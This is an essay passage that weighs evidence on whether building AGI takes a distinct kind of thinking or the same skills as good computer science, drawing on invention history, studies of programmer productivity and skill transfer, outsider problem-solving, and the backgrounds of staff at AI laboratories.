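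This example strongly supports the distinct-thinking view, because a central idea of early AI came partly from the study of administration. But the program needed Shaw too, because existing programming languages were unsuitable and the three men had to devise a new one. Simon's insight also didn't produce the best method for proving those theorems. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program based on standard methods from mathematical logic that proved more than 200 of them in a few minutes. Simon and Newell didn't regard this as a defeat, because they were more interested in how people think than in the theorems.

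None of the founders of AI research got close to AGI. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He later won the Nobel Prize in economics and shared the Turing Award with Newell, so a lack of ability or a narrow education probably doesn't explain his failure. Computers then had a tiny fraction of the power of a modern phone, so if today's methods are roughly the right ones, no combination of talents could have made them work in 1965.

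Doug Lenat had much better computers and far more time. He had taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and had won a major prize for AI researchers, as Erdem (2023) records in *Douglas B. Lenat*. The prize was for a program that invented mathematical concepts. The program made interesting discoveries for a while, then stopped, and Lenat came to believe that AI needed a large stock of common-sense knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down as logical statements. He expected Cyc to eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

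*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had taken a person-century of work and that the team had written about a million statements by hand, or 10,000 per person-year. Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million statements, or 15,000 per person-year, after roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The totals may not be fully comparable, since some staff did other work and statements vary in length. But if Cyc had begun to learn rapidly by itself, the second rate should have been far higher than the first.

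Lenat's company, Cycorp, nevertheless survived for decades. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cycorp's clients. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a related company, Lucid, worked on a system for doctors at the Cleveland Clinic. The doctors would ask in ordinary English for patients who had a certain infection after a certain operation, and the system would explain why it had chosen each one. These were real products, but customers paid for searches and databases, and their payments did not show that Cyc was approaching general intelligence.

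Some people in the field judge Cyc more favorably. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make AI based on explicit symbols work. Ramanathan Guha, who helped build Cyc and later worked at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques from Cyc have affected most people's lives. Both claims could be true even if Cyc failed at what Lenat set out to do.

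Lenat and Hinton each held to one approach for decades while many colleagues thought it was mistaken. Hinton's approach benefited whenever chips got faster or somebody collected more data, but Lenat's Cyc depended on people writing statements. Hinton's students could also enter a public contest and see how they compared with other entrants. Lenat's team published no results on the standard public tests, so outsiders had little way to tell whether Cyc was improving, and the team may have found it harder to tell too.

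### Comparing successes with failures

Histories of invention make successful inventors' qualities look more important than they were, because they rarely record enough failures to compare. Suppose 909 stubborn people and 101 others try to solve a problem, and nine of the stubborn people and one of the others succeed. The success rate is about 1% in both groups, but anyone who reads only about the ten who succeeded will see that nine were stubborn and conclude that stubbornness matters.

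Historians also tend to label a person's qualities when they already know the result. Guha recalled that people had considered starting Cyc "incredibly courageous, gutsy". After Cyc fell short, persisting with it could look like obstinacy, while Hinton's persistence came to look like foresight. If Langley's aircraft had flown in October 1903, we would probably read that he had wisely recognised the engine as the hard part.

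Each side can choose historical cases that support it. The Wright brothers and Simon fit the distinct-thinking view, while the Manhattan Project fits the same-skill view. AlexNet fits either, depending on whether the writer gives more credit to Sutskever's judgment or Krizhevsky's code.

Several popular explanations of why inventors succeed are weak once the failures are included. Persistence doesn't distinguish Hinton from Lenat, or the Wrights from Langley, who spent 17 years on flight. The atomic bomb couldn't have been built without money, but Langley and Maxim had more of it than the Wrights. Being outsiders helped the Wrights doubt the experts' tables, but Bell, Edison and Maxim were also newcomers to aeronautics. Theory doesn't consistently come before invention either. Physicists understood fission before anyone built a bomb, but engineers built AlexNet without a good theory of why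 such networks generalise as well as they do.

The evidence for technical skill is stronger, though only as a requirement. Every successful group had someone who could build things extremely well, such as Taylor, Krizhevsky, Shaw or DuPont's engineers. Most of the unsuccessful groups did too, and Manly's engine, for example, was better than the Wrights'. This fits the idea that building AGI takes the skills of good computer scientists and something else.

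The best candidate for the other skill is the ability to tell which part of a problem is holding everyone up. The Wrights focused on control, Edison's group on the cost of copper, and Li and Sutskever on data. Wilbur named control two years before anyone flew, and Li started collecting pictures six years before AlexNet, so neither had the benefit of hindsight, which makes the obstacle easy to identify. Lenat also named his obstacle in advance. He said that AI lacked common sense, and he may have been right about that, but he was wrong about how to supply it.

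Frequent testing made such mistakes easier to correct. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in 1902, while Langley launched his full-sized aircraft twice. Krizhevsky could see within a week whether a change had reduced the error. The Manhattan Project exploded only one complete bomb before using one in war, but its staff tested the parts constantly. An AGI laboratory can test quickly when it is trying to raise benchmark scores, but perhaps not when it is working on alignment.

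The cases give little reason to think that a rare kind of mind has good judgment about every problem. Edison saw what electric lighting needed but misjudged flight. Bell invented the telephone, then spent years working on kites without success. Simon helped found AI but badly underestimated how long it would take. Success with one hard problem is evidence of ability, but these men's records would have been a poor guide to whether they understood the next one.

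## What studies of problem solvers show

Edison and Simon each solved one hard problem and misjudged the next, but a few careers can't show how common that is. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have looked for patterns among thousands of scientists, inventors, programmers and schoolchildren. Nearly all of their evidence comes from problems with a clear goal, and building AGI may not have one.

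### How far apart programmers are

If building AGI takes the ordinary skills of computing at a higher level, it matters how much better the best programmers are than the rest. The most famous estimate is 28 times, from an experiment that Sackman, Erikson and Grant published in 1968. Twelve professionals each debugged two programs, one at a terminal and the other by submitting it to the computer and waiting two hours for the result. On one of the programs, the slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took 6.

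*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) points out that the 28 to 1 ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. Among people who worked under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. It falls to 9.5 to 1 without the three of the twelve programmers who chose assembly language, in which a programmer spells out each machine instruction. According to Communications of the ACM, the slowest programmer used machine language and waited for results, while the fastest used a high-level language at a terminal. *Origins of 10X*, an article from the software consultancy Construx, concedes that mixing the languages was a flaw but still defends a tenfold difference.

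The ratio of worst to best also tends to grow as a group gets bigger, because there is no limit on how long a person can take. Prechelt therefore compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. In data from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, covering 614 people, the slower person usually took about twice as long. The gap was wider for writing programs than for reviewing or modifying them. Some participants may have saved time by handing in poor work.

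In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen used data from developers who had to correct a program until its quality was acceptable. On 21 programming tasks, the top half of developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. About 30% of the variation came from the same developer doing better on some tasks than on others. A few developers were far above average, which tends to happen when several advantages multiply. For example, someone 1.5 times as good as a colleague in each of four independent respects would be about five times as productive.

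Jørgensen also describes a company where the most productive quarter of almost 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years. They completed ten times as many tasks per person as the other three quarters, although some of the programmers worked on the system only part of the time.

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggested that the best programmers might be fifty times as productive as the weakest at inventing new algorithms. The experiments can't settle this, because they timed people on tasks that nearly everyone could finish. Nobody checked whether the fast programmers were also good at research, so the experiments don't test whether programming and AGI research take the same skills either. Speed at routine tasks may also explain little of the difference between AI laboratories, because Mertens and colleagues found differences in efficiency among developers of smaller models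 that were far bigger than the gap between typical fast and slow programmers.

### Whether programming teaches people to think

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a skill helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with very different ones. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If they were right, learning to program should help a lot with debugging and very little with writing essays.

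*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren, who had an average of 25 hours of lessons. On tests of far transfer, meaning skills other than programming, pupils who had learned to program scored an average of 0.47 standard deviations higher than pupils who had not. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programming pupil scored higher than about 68% of the comparison group.

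The effect was much smaller in fair comparisons. The effect size was 0.64 when the comparison group received no special teaching, but 0.15 when that group did another activity instead of programming. An effect of 0.15 means that the average programming pupil did better than 56% of the comparison group. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from extra attention or from doing something new.

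| Skill tested | Effect of learning to program |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| Other school subjects | 0.28 |
| Literacy | −0.02 |

These figures mix both kinds of comparison group, so most of them are probably too high. Their order broadly fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory. Some of the mathematics tests covered geometry and followed lessons in Logo, a programming language children use to draw shapes.

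Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet doubt that far transfer exists. They reviewed research on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found convincing benefits only for skills similar to the ones people had practised. In 2019 they and several colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses and estimated far transfer at zero after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished results. However, *The transfer effects of computational thinking*, another meta-analysis, reports that learning to break down and solve problems as programmers do helps students in other subjects.

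This research tests the claim that skill transfers, but the sceptics' results are weak evidence about whether a database engineer can retrain as an AI researcher. The engineer would spend a year or two learning the new field directly, and would already know how to write and debug code. Sala and Gobet's results are a bigger problem for the LessWrong commenter who thought programming ability necessary for thinking well about AI risk, since programmers may be clear thinkers for reasons other than programming.

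Scherer and colleagues also describe a study in which Marcos Román-González and others gave 1,251 Spanish pupils a test of computational thinking. Scores correlated at 0.67 with problem solving and 0.44 with reasoning, which means the test shared 45% of its variation with the first and 19% with the second. So pupils who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, but a recruiter who knew only the reasoning scores would often pick the wrong pupils for programming.

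### When outsiders succeed

Adults who already have a speciality are a better guide to who might build AGI. InnoCentive, which began inside the drug maker Eli Lilly, posts firms' unsolved research problems online and pays for successful solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines 166 problems from 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them. People outside the firms solved 49 of the 166.

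Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got complete answers from 320, including 39 winners. Each person rated how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After they corrected for who had chosen to enter, each additional point on this scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The evidence for this was statistically weak, and weaker still when they excluded people who had worked in teams. Effort was a clearer predictor, with winners spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions and the others 33.

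Some of the winners had unexpected backgrounds. Four people each found a different way to meet the same request for a food-grade polymer: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist. A protein crystallographer used methods common in her own field to solve a toxicology problem on which the company had already consulted its own specialists and outside ones.

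But few of the entrants were amateurs. About 65% had doctorates, and the average distance rating was 2.9, which is inside the edge of a field, rated 4. Among the winners, 72.5% had built at least partly on a solution that they or others had already developed. People with nothing relevant to adapt probably didn't enter, so Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against concluding that experts from the most distant fields would do best. The comparison may also make outsiders look better than they are, since firms had no reason to post problems their own experts could solve.

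Women were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that exclusion from the centre of their professions may have led women to look at problems differently, or that only very confident women entered. Only seven of the surveyed winners were women, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

In 2016, Oguz Acar and Jan van den Ende analysed 230 solutions from a science contest platform and found that being an outsider was not an advantage in itself. Outsiders were more creative if they worked hard on a focused search, while insiders were more creative if they worked hard and combined many different kinds of knowledge.

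These contests are direct evidence that skill can transfer between fields with little retraining, but the skill was often a specific method that happened to fit the problem. An electrical engineer who recognises a chemistry problem as one about electric fields may solve it in a week. If building AGI depends on one missing method that already exists in, say, neuroscience, a neuroscientist could supply it in the same way, but contests can't show whether such a method exists.

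Experts can also discourage newcomers without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 small research areas in which these scientists had worked with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the increase from non-collaborators was about 38%.

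Most of this growth came from people who had done little or no work in the area before. Many were experienced scientists, and they took up the area's main questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Few of the dead scientists had been able to block them, since in their last five years only three had sat on panels that judged government grants and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the newcomers had been reluctant to challenge an eminent person.

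So a field's current members are a poor guide to who could contribute to it. This supports Carmack's reason for working apart from the big laboratories, whose researchers he thought tended to try the same things. But these newcomers mostly moved from one part of the life sciences to another, which is evidence of transfer between neighbouring fields, not of a different kind of thinking. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Training leading AI models is similar, so outsiders need access to expensive computers even if they are no longer intimidated.

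### Why inventors work in teams

A newcomer has more to learn in an old field than in a young one. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors must study for longer or learn a smaller part of it, and those who specialise need colleagues who know the rest. *As Science Evolves* represents what one person knows as the share Q/N, where Q is the number of papers that person has time to read and N is the number that exist. If N doubles and Q stays the same, the share halves.

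Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch technical fields between patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find ages for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. In *Age and Great Invention*, he found a larger change among people responsible for major ideas, who were eight years older when they began producing them at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

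He also compared fields by tracing the patents that each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventions with more earlier work behind them came from bigger teams and more specialised people. But inventors in fields with a lot of earlier work weren't noticeably older when they got their first patent. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 fields. People seem to cope with a large body of knowledge mainly by learning a narrower part of it.

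The first microprocessor took the skills of several people. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who did. If building AGI is similar, the project needs everything a good computer scientist knows and more, but no one person has to know it all. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post that opposes this theory, still acknowledges that contributing to several fields has become less common and less rewarding.

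Machine learning may be easier to enter than these averages suggest. Krizhevsky was still a graduate student when he built AlexNet. Reading the important papers may be enough to prepare someone to invent a learning method, but probably not to manage a whole training run, which needs several kinds of expertise.

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported a similar trend in almost 20 million research papers. Over 45 years, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. By the end of that period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. This supports Hallquist's view of modern science much more strongly than his examples of shared Nobel Prizes do. But it doesn't show that the same person would do better work in a team, since teams may attract more capable people and more money.

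Small teams also seem to do different work from large ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Other researchers have criticised this measure, partly because a paper can look disruptive when a database is missing its references. If the pattern is real, a new approach to AI may be unlikely to come from a large laboratory, even if such a laboratory is the best place to improve today's models.

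In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested whether each researcher achieves less than before by dividing a field's rate of progress by the number of researchers working in it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole US economy, progress per researcher had halved roughly every 13 years since the 1930s. They also found declines in farming and medicine, so Hallquist was probably right that Intel's growing need for researchers was typical.

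These results depend on counting progress in percentages. A doubling from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as a doubling from one billion to two billion, though the second adds far more transistors. The results also concern how many researchers a field needs, so they don't test any of the four claims about overlapping skills. A company that needs 18 times as many chip engineers may need more of the same expertise, or it may need many new kinds.

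### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They concluded that a discovery depends mainly on what a society already knows, because every large population contains some very able people. Their list is some evidence against the idea that AGI needs one rare mind.

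In 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so people would still make the same discoveries without the genius, but more slowly. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person made independently. Lord Kelvin, for example, shared at least 32 discoveries with others, some of them eminent scientists themselves.

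Two years later the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce a similar pattern. If 1,000 scientists each hit at random on one of 1,000 possible discoveries, the probability that exactly k of them make a given discovery is about e⁻¹/k!. We can use this to calculate expected numbers and compare them with Merton's.

| People who made the discovery | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
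|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model fits well except in the last row, probably because some discoveries are much easier than others once the groundwork exists. Nobody makes 368 of the discoveries in the model, so independent discovery is common even when many discoveries are far from inevitable. Historians also can't list the ideas that everyone missed.

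The number of shared discoveries doesn't show how rare the necessary ability is either. If a thousand people each had a one in 1,000 chance of making any given discovery, about 26% of discoveries would have more than one discoverer. The percentage would be about the same if only ten people were good enough and each had a one in ten chance. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but most mathematicians of their time couldn't have done so.

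This evidence counts against the need for one particular genius, but it doesn't show whether AGI needs a type of mind that only a few people have. It also doesn't test the four claims about overlap, because two people who make the same discovery may have the same skills or very different ones. DanNet and AlexNet, which came a year apart, were nearly simultaneous discoveries of this kind, and computer scientists built both.

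### Problems that nobody can state

Simon, the political scientist who helped write the Logic Theorist, distinguished well-structured from ill-structured problems in 1973. A well-structured problem has a clear starting point, known ways to proceed and a test for recognising a solution, while an ill-structured problem lacks at least one of these. He thought most real problems start out ill-structured, and that people then formalise them until they can split them into parts for specialists.

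Before InnoCentive posted a problem, a firm's scientists worked with InnoCentive's staff to write two or three pages explaining the problem and how they would judge a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani's sample therefore leaves out problems for which the scientists couldn't say what they wanted, and these matter most to people who think AGI needs different thinking. Even with these descriptions, outsiders left 70% of the problems unsolved, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that some firms may have divided up or described their problems badly.

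A problem can be very hard and still have a clear test. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, built a clock accurate enough to do it, though Isaac Newton had thought the answer had to come from astronomy. The judges could send a clock on a voyage and check whether it gave the longitude to within half a degree, so they didn't have to know beforehand which approach would work.

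A clear test makes a crowd of outsiders much more useful. If n people try a problem independently and each has a probability p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, ten people have a 9.6% chance and 240 people have a 91% chance. But to benefit from the larger crowd, the organiser must be able to recognise a correct answer. If every proposal looks equally good and the organiser picks one at random, the chance of picking a correct one is still 1%, however many people enter. Yudkowsky thought that funders of alignment research were in roughly this position.

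Some evidence suggests that the two types of problem draw on partly different skills. In 2003 Namsoo Shin, David Jonassen and Steven McGee gave ninth-grade students astronomy problems of both types. Knowledge of the subject and skill at justifying an answer predicted success on both. On ill-structured problems, students also did better if they monitored their own thinking well and had a good attitude towards science. This fits the claim that one set of skills contains the other, though school astronomy is very different from AI research.

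Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied how people find a problem to work on. They gave 31 art students a table of objects and asked each to arrange some of them and draw the result. Students who handled more objects and kept changing their plans made drawings that judges considered more original, and they tended to be more successful artists seven years later. The sample was tiny and success in art depends heavily on taste, but the experiment measured how people find problems, which contests with a fixed problem cannot do.

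Building AGI involves both types of problem. Reducing a model's error at predicting text and raising its benchmark score are well-structured problems, so people from many backgrounds can try ideas and see which ones work. Choosing text prediction as a route to general intelligence was less structured, because nobody could test beforehand whether a better predictor would also learn to reason. Once somebody had made that choice, people could do much of the remaining work through ordinary engineering and experiments. Alignment hasn't reached that stage, because nobody has a test that prize judges could use to recognise a solution.

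## Who works at AI laboratories and where they came from

AI laboratories have progressed quickly on problems that have a clear test, though alignment does not have one yet. Anthropic estimates in *Shape how AI meets the world*, a page for job applicants, that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning. About half have doctorates, and some never went to college.

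### Degrees and earlier jobs

The July 2025 version of Anthropic's *Join the team* page had the same two figures. Either the proportions held as the company grew or the company did not update the figures. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, since a physicist with a doctorate and no machine learning experience belongs to both halves.

According to an employee's informal count from Anthropic's early years, 12 of 24 technical staff had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Nobody had a doctorate in machine learning, though the company had hired two people with one by the time the employee posted the count. Computer science was the most common degree among the other 12, one of whom had only a high-school equivalency certificate.

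Some of the physicists are probably there because of the founders. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish all trained in physics, and founders tend to hire people they know or whose training they can judge. Two philosophers out of 24 is a lot for a technology company, which might seem to support Deutsch's view, but the employee didn't record what they worked on.

AMiner's *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, covers the 87 people whom OpenAI credited with ChatGPT. Their average age was 32. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 33% of them, a master's for 30% and a doctorate for 37%. (The text counts 28 doctorates, but the percentages fit 30.) About 81% came from other companies, including ten people from Google and others from businesses such as Stripe and Dropbox. Another 13% came straight from university. A quarter of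 the team had worked on Codex, OpenAI's earlier model for writing code, so many of them had learned a good deal on the job before they built ChatGPT.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, draws on a partly separate group of people. Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tested the popular claim that inexperienced recruits had built its models. DeepSeek's 31 main contributors had more than 1,500 citations each on average, a high number for inexperienced researchers. But the median was only about 700, so a few highly cited people raised the average.

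A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 people listed as authors on seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 with traceable careers, 53.5% had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The main contributors' median citation count had risen to 1,200, partly because DeepSeek's own papers had become famous, so it is a poor measure of how experienced they were before that success.

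The American laboratories compete, but many of their leaders and researchers have worked at the same places. Pasricha, in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, reviewed the work histories of leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Cohere, and found that many had worked at Google. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, trace many of these careers to Google Brain, a research group where Sutskever, Amodei and Chris Olah all worked before joining OpenAI. Amodei and Olah then left to help found Anthropic. Google DeepMind is still losing researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data in Fortune (2026). Similar backgrounds at these laboratories therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence, because some of the same people built models at two or three of them.

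Fletcher and Khan also think that this network lacks people from distant fields, such as cognitive science and developmental psychology, and that the laboratories explore fewer approaches as a result. Carmack had made much the same complaint. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, studied computer science, designed video games and then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Some people from other fields do work at the laboratories, and a few run them, though there may be too few to change which approaches most researchers try.

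### Who gets hired

Anthropic's figure of one half doesn't show how much machine learning experience helps an applicant, because we don't know who applied. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 without experience and 100 with it, and the company hires five from each group. Half of the new staff have no experience, but an experienced applicant was nine times as likely to get a job. If 500 people had applied from each group, the figure would still be one half, but applicants with and without experience would have been equally likely to get a job.

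AI laboratories can be very selective. More than a third of the ChatGPT team had studied at Stanford, Berkeley or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People hired by a leading laboratory without the usual experience probably impressed the interviewers in another way, so they may be more capable on average than the specialists they work with. If they do equally well, that doesn't show the specialists' experience was useless. Equal performance fits the claim that computer science and AGI research draw on the same general ability, but it is much weaker evidence that an ordinary good programmer could do the work.

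Anthropic's technical interviews include live coding, so nearly everyone who passes can program. That may be sensible, but it means we can't tell from the staff whether people who can't program would have been useful.

Both of Anthropic's pages are recruitment material, so the company has a reason to sound welcoming. The 2025 version adds that some roles require experience of machine learning. It also says that Anthropic believes large models have removed the boundary between engineering and research. Anthropic gives everyone the title "Member of Technical Staff", and engineers are often the first authors of its papers. Yet it found applicants "strongly bimodal", meaning that most had a lot of experience in either engineering or research, with few in between. It adapted its interviews accordingly, and advises engineers to apply as engineers because they will perform better.

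Research and engineering work have merged at Anthropic more than the training for them has. DeepMind kept the two jobs more separate, at least in the early 2020s. People familiar with its hiring said it expected research scientists, but not research engineers, to have doctorates.

Most jobs at AI companies aren't in research. Epoch AI counted job advertisements and found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up about 30% at each. Advertisements are only a rough guide to staff numbers, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Even so, working at OpenAI is poor evidence that someone helped to invent what it sells.

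### Habits that engineers have to unlearn

Brockman himself came to AI from another field. He looked at AI in 2008, decided that it wouldn't work any time soon, and built infrastructure for web start-ups instead. In 2022 he wrote that many of OpenAI's best engineers had also come from other fields. He thought "a specific flavor of technical humility" mostly separated the half who succeeded from the half who didn't.

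According to Brockman, engineers who succeed are happy to be wrong, because it means they have learned something, and they aren't afraid of not knowing. They also don't push a solution that their colleagues resist until they have enough experience of the field to be sure that it fits. His reason is that many intuitions that engineers value don't apply to machine learning.

While training AlexNet, Krizhevsky and his colleagues switched off a random half of the artificial neurons in some layers each time they showed the network a picture. This kept neurons from depending on particular others being there, so the network learned patterns that also worked on new pictures. An engineer who has spent years making systems reliable would see the missing neurons as a fault, but keeping them all on during training would have made the network worse.

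Psychologists call it negative transfer when an old skill interferes with a new task. Brockman's account suggests that the same person experiences both positive and negative transfer. The ability to write fast, correct code carries over, but the person may have to give up their confidence about what a good system looks like. Unlearning a habit is less demanding than learning a new kind of thinking, and scientists in most experimental fields would recognise the humility he describes.

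It is hard to conclude more from Brockman's estimate that about half succeed, because he didn't define success and the engineers he watched were probably much better than average. There is also nothing to compare the figure with. If half of good engineers also failed when they moved into other specialities, such as chip design, AI would be no harder to enter than those. A comparison with physicists or people with doctorates in machine learning would also help, but Brockman gave no success rate for either.

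### Carmack's second career

Carmack's attempt to build AGI is a test of how useful a great programmer's skills are for the task. He became famous for programming the games *Doom* and *Quake*, then worked on rockets at Armadillo Aerospace and virtual-reality headsets at Oculus. In about 2019 he spent a week away with a computer and reference material, rebuilding the basic methods of machine learning for himself. Altman later invited him to a conference, where Brockman and Sutskever tried to recruit him to OpenAI. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that he was flattered, because he was not "a machine learning expert by any means".

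Carmack asked Sutskever for a reading list and read all of the roughly 40 research papers on it. Sutskever told him that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered. A field whose main ideas fit into about 40 papers is unusually easy for an experienced engineer to enter, though learning what researchers already know is different from finding what they have missed.

John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in 2022. He planned to spend several years on small experiments and to buy a lot of computing power only after he had found some of the missing ideas. Earlier in his career, he had been crushed when a clever idea failed, so he trained himself to make a game of how quickly he could refute his own ideas, a habit close to the humility Greg Brockman looks for.

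Carmack described Keen's progress in a 2025 talk at a conference in Edmonton, summarised in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). By then the company had six researchers, including Sutton. The slides for the talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list "missteps". One was working at "too low level", a natural mistake for someone who made his reputation by getting the most out of slow computers. Another was avoiding larger experiments for too long. Avoiding them had been part of his plan, but this is risky if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of the most valuable ideas look modest at small scale.

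Keen doesn't work on large language models, which in Carmack's view "can know everything without learning anything". He wants a program that learns from a single stream of experience, as an animal does. In most reinforcement learning research, the game waits while the program decides what to do, and the program can often play many copies at once. Carmack also wants a program that has played many games to be better at starting a new one. This is difficult, and his slides cite DeepMind's Gato, which learned a new game better from scratch than by building on its earlier training. Carmack's own career raises the same question of whether earlier learning helps with a new task.

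*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's main published result, a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and moves an ordinary joystick. The whole system costs less than $1,000 to build. It learned six games, with about five and a half hours of practice in each run, and the experiments ran for nearly 145 hours without anyone stepping in. When the team moved the trained programs to a second robot of the same design, the programs did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle went in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. Performance improved in the two games where the team let the program keep learning on the new robot.

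Much of this is excellent engineering. Screws worked loose, plastic gears wore out and the joysticks failed, so the team changed the parts, smoothed the robot's movements and added a reflex that cuts a motor's power for a thousandth of a second when it strains. But Javed and colleagues used largely existing learning methods, and they don't present the result as one of the half-dozen insights that Carmack thought were missing. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already described a DeepMind program that learned to play seven simulated Atari games from the screen image. Keen's robot has a harder task in one respect, because the game continues during the roughly 165 milliseconds the robot takes to respond.

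The kind of model Carmack decided not to build has done better so far. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as it plays them, though those games wait for the player to act, unlike Keen's. Carmack planned to spend a decade on AGI and has several years left. If he fails, it will be hard to tell whether his background was the reason, because he also chose an unpopular approach and a small budget. He has already shown that a very good systems engineer can learn the field in middle age, recruit one of its pioneers and publish respectable research.

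### The authors of decisive papers

Few people at a laboratory make advances that the rest of the field depends on, so the people who wrote the decisive papers are a stricter test than the staff as a whole. Two of the five papers in the table were fairly clear choices, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in efficiency to the Transformer and the corrected recipe. The other three led more directly to ChatGPT.

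| Paper | What it contributed | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | The network design behind most language models | Eight people trained in computing or mathematics, two of them with doctorates |
| Scaling laws (OpenAI, 2020) | A way to predict how much a bigger model will improve | Ten people, including four who trained as physicists |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | A model that could do new tasks from a few examples | First author Tom Brown, a software engineer who taught himself machine learning |
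| Corrected recipe (DeepMind, 2022) | A better balance between model size and data | First author Jordan Hoffmann, with a doctorate in applied mathematics |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Training a model to follow instructions | First author Long Ouyang, with a doctorate in psychology |

The Transformer is the best case for the same-skill view. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, lists its authors as equal contributors and describes what each did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older step-by-step design with attention, which lets each word in a text draw directly on any other. Noam Shazeer worked out several of the essential formulas. Others built and tested many versions. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, then an undergraduate intern, replaced the original code with a new system that greatly improved the results and sped up the research. All of this is recognisably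 computer science, and most of the team did it without a doctorate.

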